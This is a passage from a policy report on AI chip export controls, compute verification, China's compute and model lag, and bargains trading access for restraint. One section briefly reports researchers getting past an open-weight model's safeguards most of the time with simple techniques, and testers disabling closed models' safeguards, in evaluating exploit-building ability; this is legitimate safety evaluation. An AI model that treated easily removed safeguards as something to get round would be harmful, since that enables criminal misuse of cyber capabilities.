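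Better measurement can partly reduce the conflict. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have recovered the design of AI models, and even their weights, from physical signals such as power use. A probe that detects training could leak the secrets a developer most wants to protect. But Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements. A developer might accept a slower probe, or a meter on the whole building, more readily than a fast probe on every chip.

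Refusing an intrusive check is therefore weak evidence of bad intentions, since a company may keep inspectors out of its data centre to protect trade secrets. It has fewer innocent reasons for refusing to confirm which country its chips are in. This location check is the only one that Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective and don't consider invasive, so it is a good one to ask for first.

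### What no meter can show

These methods all measure something physical, such as a chip's location, an electrical current or a number of operations, but they don't measure what a computation is for. Training a model to design medicines and training one to design toxins could use the same chips for the same time and draw the same power.

Monitoring that detects only training would also miss most misuse of existing models, because running a finished model is inference, not training. Adapting a finished model to a new purpose involves training, but according to Ansari it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, so it may fall below any limit that officials would enforce.

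The provider of a hosted model can at least read users' requests, but a cloud operator would have to examine its customers' code and data to learn as much.

Officials can allow for this when they write the conditions of a sale or rental. An inspector can check a promise to keep 1,000 chips in Malaysia, and can come fairly close to checking a promise not to train large models on them. But the certification for chip sales to China requires a promise that the buyer will not use the chips for military purposes. No instrument can confirm that, so officials who rely on the promise are still relying on their judgment of the buyer.

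## Whether withholding slows its targets

Refusing a customer prevents harm only indirectly. The refusal has to leave the customer with less compute, the shortage has to weaken or delay its models, and that has to reduce the harm done with them. Any of these steps can fail. The customer may smuggle chips, a laboratory short of chips may learn to train more efficiently, and a delay may pass without anyone using it to prepare.

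Most of the evidence concerns China, whose access to advanced chips the United States has restricted since October 2022.

### How much compute China has

Analysts usually count compute in "H100-equivalents", dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs and production data, about 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. The gap has been growing. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter, puts the yearly US share at 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

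China's total is harder to estimate. In April 2026 two analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk each tried, without sharing their numbers until they had finished. One added up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling reports and rented compute, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, calculated that China's AI industry needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents for the work it does. If 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, the total is about 2.8 million.

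The agreement is only limited reassurance, because the second analyst thought the share of chips at work could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. Even the high figure is modest compared with American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

Chinese factories supply little of this computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, and China struggles to make enough. Huawei has also used processors made abroad. According to Heim in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC unlawfully made about 3 million processor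 dies for Huawei through a proxy company, with the combined power of roughly a million Nvidia H100 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers supplied China with between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute at the time. One way to look for smuggling is to compare two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If each chip cost $35,000 including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 90,000 chips. This calculation covers only one route, and honest differences in how customs officers classify goods can also produce a gap.

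Individual cases suggest the larger estimates are at least possible. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, which denies wrongdoing, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

The same article estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of its compute in clusters large enough to train leading models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Before the new US rule on remote access, Chinese companies expected to rent much more. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

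Early signs suggest the rule is reducing supply. Moonshot AI dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to press reports collected in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. But the rule's effect depends heavily on how BIS applies the exemption for recommendation systems. The company that runs the two largest rented sites in Malaysia earns 69% of its revenue from one short-video company, probably ByteDance. That customer could claim the exemption by saying it uses the chips to recommend videos.

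American controls do not explain the whole gap in compute, because Chinese companies also have less money. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the biggest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for China's. That ratio of 7.5 to 1 is close to the ratio of about 7 to 1 in compute supplied since 2022. Money might therefore account for much of the gap, although Chinese companies might have spent more if they had been free to buy the chips they wanted.

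The controls also have not stopped China's compute from growing; at most, they have slowed its growth. The research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur forecast growth of 87.9% in 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*.

### How far behind the models are

The best models with open weights are Chinese, so analysts often use the lag of open models to judge how far behind China is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the lag for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days, up from 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier. By this measure the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

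Other measures give longer lags. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a range of four to 14. In cybersecurity, the best open model in October 2026 was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and it was six to seven months behind, as reported by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier found a lag of four to seven months for two older open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

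The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and reports a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how it handles new problems.

A lag of a few months can also hide a large difference in ability. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in a browser's software. The model never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. (The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards.)

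Percentage gaps can be even more misleading. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI leads disappear within months, citing a fall in the US-Chinese performance gap from nine to two percent in 13 months. Heffernan gives a similar figure of 2.7% for March 2026, when the best American model scored 1,503 on a popular ranking based on users' preferences and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. But the ranking's zero point is arbitrary, so only the 39-point difference is meaningful. It implies that users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, which is a small advantage in ordinary conversation and little evidence of how the models compare at hacking or research.

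### What a shortage of compute does to a laboratory

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how many months ahead of China the United States is because of its greater compute. According to Heffernan's summary of the analysis, the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, which by itself would imply a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about six and a half months, because Chinese laboratories close roughly half the gap by distilling American models.

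A sixteenfold ratio is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months of delay. Halving a rival's compute would then delay its models by about three months. By the same arithmetic, distillation helps Chinese laboratories as much as quadrupling their compute would, which makes protecting hosted models about as important as restricting chips. If the laboratories' own algorithms explain some of the recovery, though, distillation helps them less.

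A month of delay in compute therefore delays models by less than a month. ChinaTalk calculates that for every tenth of China's rented compute that the new rule stops, China will reach a given level of compute a bit more than a month later, measured at the end of 2028. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the Institute for Progress expected China's compute to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. At that pace, a total delay of six months would leave China with about 28% less compute at any given time. At three and a quarter months per doubling of compute, this would set China's models back by only about a month and a half.

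Individual companies could lose much more than this. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters, in the report that The Business Times carried, that the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to compute abroad. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about three months behind when it came out. If its later models were also three months behind at release, Moonshot's average lag would rise from about six months to nine, because each model would have to last twice as long.

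This is one anonymous person's forecast about a complete cut-off, which hasn't happened. Moonshot has been looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Zhipu's experience is also hard to interpret. Its GLM-5.5 is late, but a source blamed this partly on American companies' better defences against distillation. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models about three or four times its size.

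Measuring how far the best model lags also misses some effects of a chip shortage. Heim compares chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many. Similarly, a laboratory can put most of its chips into training a flagship model and then have too few left to serve customers. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes two problems that wouldn't show up in a benchmark score. Moonshot's users complained that Kimi K2 was painfully slow after its launch in 2025, and DeepSeek reportedly postponed a model to avoid similar trouble.

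### Why the lag does not measure the effect of controls

Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparing China's actual lag with the lag it would have had without them, and nobody can observe the latter. A seven-month lag is consistent with the controls having added six months or nothing at all.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that a lab with little compute can develop better algorithms, copy other labs' innovations or train on their models' answers. Any of these would shorten the lag even while the controls were working. China also has plenty of talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees there, and a growing number stay, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Lack of capital, by contrast, lengthens the lag. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that Chinese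 labs are short of compute because of both export controls and limited funds.

American companies' release decisions also affect the figure, because Raschka compares only publicly available models. If Anthropic or OpenAI holds back a stronger model for six months, Chinese laboratories will appear to have caught up a little even if their own models haven't improved.

The new rule may allow a better test. Moonshot and Alibaba depend heavily on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, while DeepSeek and Zhipu have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If rented compute matters as much as American officials think, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind DeepSeek and Zhipu during 2027. This comparison would control for anything that affects all Chinese laboratories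 equally, such as the supply of graduates. It would still be confounded, because American developers tightened their defences against distillation in the same months and some laboratories probably relied on distillation more than others.

### What American suppliers lose

Economists have found it easier to measure the costs to suppliers. In 2024 Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han and two colleagues studied American companies whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls. Together, the affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, bank loans and employment fell. They also stopped selling to some Chinese customers whom the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no sign that the suppliers had replaced lost customers with new ones elsewhere.

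These results cover technology exports in general, and AI chips may be different. When demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, Nvidia loses little if it can't sell a chip to a buyer in Shanghai, because it can sell the same chip to one in Texas. It loses much more on products that only Chinese customers want. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to satisfy the export rules for China. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell.

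Data centre owners are also exposed, since they can't move a building to another market. The rule on remote access has left Asia with surplus capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### Whether scarcity creates a substitute

Critics say the controls push China to build its own industry sooner, and there is some evidence for this. ServerNews reports that Huawei has brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming system to Huawei's. A laboratory that has made this switch has less reason to go back to Nvidia, even if the US government eases the controls.

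Supporters reply that controls take years to work. Chips that a company already owns keep running, and Chinese companies stockpiled memory before the US government restricted it. They expect the shortage to get worse as those stocks age.

The two claims imply different trends in the compute gap. If domestic substitution were closing it, China's share of the world's new compute should be rising. So far the American share has risen instead, and the Institute for Progress expected about 65% of China's compute in 2027 to come from American-designed chips. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the estimated capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, by Epoch AI's calculation. The evidence so far therefore better supports the delayed effect, although American companies' huge spending would have raised the US share even without withholding.

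Both claims could be right over different periods. Chan told VOA that the gap between Chinese and American models will probably widen in the near term, while the shift to domestic chips could make China less vulnerable later. Triolo called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

Restricting chips also has a different effect from restricting the equipment and components used to make them. A buyer who is refused H200s becomes a customer for Huawei, but restricting memory or chipmaking equipment limits how many customers Huawei can serve. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* suggests that well-enforced controls extended to key equipment and components could delay China's independence in chips until the late 2030s. It also accepts that China would be in a strong position if AI progress turned out to be slow. A ten-year delay is worth much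 more to someone who expects the decisive advances within five years than to someone who expects them in twenty.

Anthropic goes further and argues that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The lower figure is plausible on the Institute for Progress's estimates, since ending distillation alone would restore a lead of about 13 months. For a lead of 24 months, the compute ratio would have to rise from 16 to roughly 170, or about three and a half more doublings. That would require the controls to become far more effective than they have ever been, unless AI progress accelerated in the United States alone.

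### Two precedents

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The members kept common lists of goods, and generally all of them had to agree before one could sell a listed item.

The Soviet Union responded with espionage and copying. In the late 1960s it decided to build computers modelled on the System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. The first copies came out in the early 1970s, after IBM had introduced the next generation. Copying helped the Soviet Union follow IBM, but it tied the country to designs that were several years old.

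East Germany made one of the most determined attempts to replace Western chips. By the late 1980s it could produce 256-kilobit memory chips, but it was still far from having a useful supply of them. In October 1989 its chief planner, Gerhard Schürer, told the country's leaders that each one cost 534 marks to make, when the world price was four or five West German marks.

This counts against the idea that scarcity soon produces a competitive industry. It is much weaker evidence that CoCom caused the lag, because centrally planned factories had little reason to innovate and would probably have fallen behind anyway. China's companies compete with one another, sell worldwide and had decades of access to Western tools before the controls, so they should do better than East Germany did. CoCom was also expensive for the countries that ran it. A panel of the US National Academies estimated in 1987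 that export controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985.

Limits on encryption failed much faster. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, and companies could usually export only products with keys of 40 bits or less. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values (about 1.1 trillion), few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez did this in eight days, using spare computing time on office workstations. A 128-bit key, which Americans could use within the country, has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, far too many to try.

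Foreigners who wanted strong encryption could get it despite US export limits. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Later, volunteers in Europe scanned its code from printed books, which Americans could legally export. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. The US government dropped most of the limits in 2000.

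US export controls on encryption did have an effect, but mostly on people they weren't aimed at. Ordinary foreign customers got weak encryption because they used whatever came with their browser, while a careful criminal could download PGP. In 2015, 15 years after the US abandoned the rule, security researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which made Americans' own connections less secure.

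Chips resemble the goods CoCom controlled, and published model weights resemble PGP. A hosted model resembles neither, but if a competitor distils it and publishes the result, that copy resembles PGP too. These precedents suggest that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are more likely to work than attempts to restrict a model after someone has published a comparable one.

### From delay to less harm

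The clearest evidence on this last step comes from cybersecurity. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published through Anthropic, reports that the defenders in Project Glasswing had Claude Mythos Preview for about five months before Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which anyone can download and which, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits. The researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques.

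Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had argued in June that progress in open models left little point in debating whether to withhold such capabilities. Uren is right that withholding cannot keep them from attackers permanently, but it gave the defenders five extra months, which they used.

No one knows how much harm this prevented. Attackers might never have found many of the 10,000 or more flaws that the defenders discovered, and they can exploit others before users install the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

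Delaying a rival state is also supposed to reduce harm by giving the country in the lead more time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that a lead over authoritarian countries gives democracies room to slow down and make AI safer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer. This gap in the argument is serious because if any lead seems too small to risk, the leading companies will never slow down, and the extra months will do nothing for safety.

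The delay may not matter much for narrow military systems either, since they need little compute. Withholding compute is more likely to limit activities that need many copies of a strong model at once, such as mass surveillance or a large campaign of automated attacks. No one has published a measurement of how much of this activity the controls have prevented.

Chip export controls may also have made criminal misuse of AI more likely. Mint suggests that Chinese companies publish their models' weights partly because they are short of chips. A laboratory that can't serve its customers can let companies with more chips run the model instead. Chinese developers have other motives for open releases, including winning users abroad. But if the shortage contributes even modestly, controls meant to slow the Chinese state have also helped make capable models, with safeguards that are easy to remove,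 available to any criminal with enough hardware to run them.

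## Using access as a threat or a bargain

The controls described so far mostly aim at denial, which is limiting a customer's compute whatever the customer says or does. A supplier can also use access to change a customer's behaviour, by threatening to cut it off or by offering it in return for a promise. These aims conflict because a threat or an offer works only if the supplier will supply any customer who complies, and denial means refusing even those customers.

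Denial is also hard to sustain. In *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions*, the political scientist Drezner (2026) points out that denial needs cooperation from nearly every supplier and rewards smugglers by outlawing ordinary trade, and that the target can look for substitutes. He makes a partial exception for goods with a monopoly supplier, and the most advanced AI chips come close to having one.

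Drezner also criticises the US habit of using the same sanctions for too many purposes. Chip controls have this problem. BIS introduced them in 2022 to keep advanced chips from China's military, but by 2025 US officials were offering some restricted chips in trade talks. An ally that gives up its own sales to China to support the controls may reasonably ask why the US is offering to relax them in a trade deal.

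### What a threat needs

A threat to withhold access works best on a customer that depends on the supply, knows what the supplier wants, believes the supplier will act, and expects better treatment if it complies. Suppose that losing access would cost a company L and that meeting the demand would cost it C. The company should comply if

(r − k) × L > C

where r is the chance that the supplier cuts it off if it refuses, and k is the chance that the supplier cuts it off even if it complies.

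With L at 100, r at 90% and k at 10%, the company should accept any demand that costs it less than 80. If k is 60%, it should accept only demands that cost less than 30. Making the threat certain, with r at 100%, would raise that limit only to 40, while lowering k to 10% would raise it to 80. A vague demand lowers the limit, as a high k does, because the company can't tell what would satisfy the supplier. If the company could replace half of the lost supply, L would fall to 50 and all these limits would halve.

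Governments tend to work on making their threats credible and neglect the promise not to punish those who comply. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, traces the need for both to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that the threat "One more step and I shoot" needs the implied promise "And if you stop I won't". The paper argues that power makes the threat more credible but the promise less so.

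A survey asked a representative sample of Americans to respond to an imaginary dispute with China. When the scenario made China more powerful, respondents found its threats more believable and its promises less believable. A history of restraint made its promises more believable. Survey respondents aren't heads of government, but the results fit the American record. According to *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on nuclear diplomacy, US threats have succeeded only 18% to 31% of the time, depending on how one counts.

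### Chokepoints and who controls them

Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that a government with legal authority over a hub can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect, or read what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. By 2016 SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, so a bank without access struggled to move money across borders.

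A government also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman describe how American intelligence agencies read much of the world's internet traffic, although the government had no legal way to order internet companies to cut another country off.

BIS has the legal means to restrict access to AI chips, but the supply chain's hubs are in several countries. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), TSMC in Taiwan makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The US therefore depends on its allies' cooperation. The leading hosted models are American, but the government's legal power over them is less certain, as the dispute over the June order to Anthropic showed.

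Farrell and Newman expected targets to respond by moving away from the hubs. In April 2018 the US barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. In June it agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by the US government. The government then lifted the ban.

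The US ban worked because ZTE depended on American parts, knew what it had to do and got its supply back when it complied. But Farrell and Newman report that the ban also appears to have made the Chinese government reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Reducing that reliance would make China less vulnerable to similar bans.

### Why allies concede more

Governments often sanction adversaries but rarely win concessions from them. They are reluctant to sanction allies, though those sanctions can achieve a lot. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, explains this by the future disputes each side expects. An adversary expects more of them and fears that conceding now will weaken it in the next one, which raises C in the formula above. An ally expects few disputes, so it worries less about setting a precedent.

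In the early 1990s, international sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, but Iraq left Kuwait only when a military coalition drove it out. Israel, by contrast, made a concession after the US withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees over the building of settlements. Israeli voters replaced their government in 1992, and the new one agreed to freeze new settlements in return for the guarantees.

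Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, found strong statistical support for the theory. But part of the pattern may come from how governments choose their targets. They usually threaten an ally only when the ally has much more to lose than they do, and such threats would often succeed anyway.

If the theory holds for chips, threatening to withhold them should get the US little from China and considerably more from friendly countries that want to buy them.

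### Whether selling keeps China dependent

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the US should sell chips to China. Developers write software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to Huawei's takes time and money, so each sale makes switching harder. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

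Some officials have made similar arguments. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said in January that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said more bluntly in July 2025 that the US should sell enough for Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

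Critics answer that Chinese companies will use the chips to train better models while building replacements. They also say a cut-off works only once, because a customer who has been cut off will avoid depending on that supplier again.

Both sides can draw some evidence from the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. The US government restricted it in April 2025 and relented in July, as part of a truce in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets, so access to the chip did help win a concession. But the Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying it, reportedly in part because Lutnick's remark had offended senior officials. The remark also gave China good reason to buy fewer chips, because it suggested that the US wanted to make China dependent on them.

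President Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 in December 2025. By November 2026, about 600,000 were awaiting shipment in Hong Kong while China withheld approval for large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Those chips would have added more than a fifth to China's estimated compute.

China did let in some American AI chips. Several large internet companies each got about 10,000, and officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited quantities for training. The officials wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for running finished models. China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, although the US had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China by May.

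This is close to what the critics predicted. China was buying American chips for the work its own chips did worst, while reserving much of the remaining demand for its own chipmakers. The sales did not stop the government from trying to replace Nvidia.

But Chinese companies still badly want American chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, in The Indian Express, quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying the new rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China". It also describes research that found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

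Huang is therefore right that Chinese companies depend on Nvidia, even four years after the first controls. It is less clear that selling more chips has increased that dependence. The laboratories that rent Nvidia chips abroad have been slower to adapt to Huawei's, but perhaps only because those that already planned to switch made less effort to get Nvidia chips.

The US would also find this dependence hard to exploit by selling chips, because buyers can keep using the chips they own for years after a cut-off. Renting chips to Chinese companies would therefore give a government more leverage than selling to them, but the US eased sales in January 2026 and restricted rentals in November.

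Chinese buyers also have little reason to believe that complying will secure their supply. Those who accepted the conditions for licensed H200s lost access anyway when Nvidia stopped shipping them in November. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company did not explain why.

The rule on remote access took effect on the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero attributes the latest restrictions to divisions within the administration. Eastland reports that Congress is close to banning sales of Blackwell-class chips.

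*When Do Threats Work?* discusses "spoilers", third parties who might punish a target even after it has made a deal. A government that wants concessions has to show that it controls these spoilers. Trump would have trouble showing this, because Congress, his own departments and Nvidia could each take away what he had offered. China would therefore have to trust any promise of chips less, however much its companies wanted them.

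### The nuclear bargain

The best-known exchange of access for restraint is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. In return, they can get civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s, though alliances and the difficulty of building a bomb probably explain some of the difference.

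The NPT became possible only when it suited both superpowers. Hatz describes research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. By the time of the NPT, the two countries were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both wanted to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons of their own. China could easily see an American-led agreement on AI as a similar attempt to preserve American dominance.

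Access sometimes helped the programmes that the terms were meant to prevent. India never joined the NPT, but it had promised Canada that it would use a Canadian-supplied reactor peacefully. It used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. Iraq worked secretly on a bomb while it was a party to the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

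*When Do Threats Work?* counts at least 21 attempts by other governments to stop such programmes with threats. In several cases, the target did not expect compliance to help. South Africa's leaders thought that other countries would go on punishing them for apartheid even if they gave up their weapons programme. Iraq destroyed its programme after the 1991 Gulf War but never gave a full account of it. Saddam Hussein concluded that he could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

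Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003, after the US and Britain had worked hard to reassure him. They shared what they already knew about the programme, so that he would not fear that admitting to it would bring new demands. Eight years later, their aircraft helped to overthrow him. Iran agreed to limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and the US withdrew from the agreement in 2018. These cases make it harder for the US to persuade anyone that giving up a dangerous AI programme would be safe.

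### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, proposes adapting the nuclear bargain to AI in a plan called "Chips for Peace." Member countries would hold their most advanced AI developers to common safety standards and share the benefits of AI, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little. They would also coordinate export controls on chips and cloud computing so that outsiders could not undercut the agreement. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models. This would be a serious threat because the US and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

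Each state would enforce the standards at home, while international experts and other members checked its work. O'Keefe considers this more realistic than a global regulator. It suits a world where private companies develop AI and governments police them honestly. A government that built its own military models, or wanted to protect a favoured company, would have to police itself.

Sharing the benefits is difficult too, because a state that had received chips and model weights could leave the agreement and keep them. Members could withdraw subsidised access to hosted models, another of O'Keefe's options, but they could not take back expertise they had helped a country build. The benefits that are easiest to withdraw also leave the recipient most dependent, so a government that distrusts the members will prefer benefits it can keep. O'Keefe would give recipient states a large say in what they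 get. This might also answer some of the criticism Hatz describes, that a club of advanced states would widen global inequality.

O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join. China's chip industry makes this an important question. If China could supply itself and others with good chips, expulsion would threaten only states that China was unwilling to help.

### The Gulf agreements

The US has made bargains of this kind with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Emirati AI company G42 made concessions before the current agreements. In 2024 it sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42.

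The Trump administration then turned to negotiating with individual countries. Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussed chips as leverage for such deals a week before the Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. Later that month, the US and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Under a draft agreement that Reuters described, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

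In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the US at least as large as those it got at home, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones to keep chips from reaching other countries. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, announced that it would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, beginning with 18,000.

Approvals came more slowly than announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. For G42, that was about a third of a year's supply under the draft agreement, and actual deliveries could be lower. OpenAI and its partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus, 4% of its planned capacity, in 2026. The UAE's position has since improved because it now has a presumption of approval.

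The 2025 authorisations came with security and reporting requirements. The plan to put most of the UAE's chips in American-run data centres is probably a stronger check, because American companies would keep control of the chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) supported the Gulf partnerships but wanted safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the United States in compute. That concern is about how much power the two countries would gain, and it would apply even if no chips reached China.

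The UAE has made larger concessions than China has, as Drezner's theory would predict. But the UAE also had few other sources of comparable chips in large numbers, so the case does not show that friendship alone made the difference.

### What a kept promise reveals

A customer's promise is evidence of their intentions only if a dishonest customer would be less likely to make it. Offering more valuable access in return tends to weaken that evidence, because it attracts dishonest customers too.

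The same applies to governments that join American-led arrangements. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), Israel and Qatar joined the same AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. The two countries have no formal diplomatic relations. Their decisions suggest that both governments valued access but provide little evidence of how either would use it.

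Expensive steps reveal more about a customer's intentions, especially when the customer takes them before the reward is guaranteed. A company that planned to pass chips to Chinese partners would have been less willing than G42 to give up its Chinese investments and equipment. But this is mainly evidence about diversion, which is also the focus of the Gulf agreements' public terms. A government could keep every promise about diversion and still use the chips to spy on its own citizens.

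Terms can be worthwhile even if they reveal nothing about a customer's intentions, because a dishonest customer will comply as long as it expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Suppose future supply is worth 10 a year to a government, and inspectors would catch cheating 60% of the time, which would end the supply. With five years of supply left, the expected loss from cheating is 0.6 × 50, or 30. With one year left, it is only 6. A supplier should therefore deliver in instalments and always have something valuable left to withhold. This is fairly practical with chips, since customers want newer ones every few years, and easier still with rented compute.

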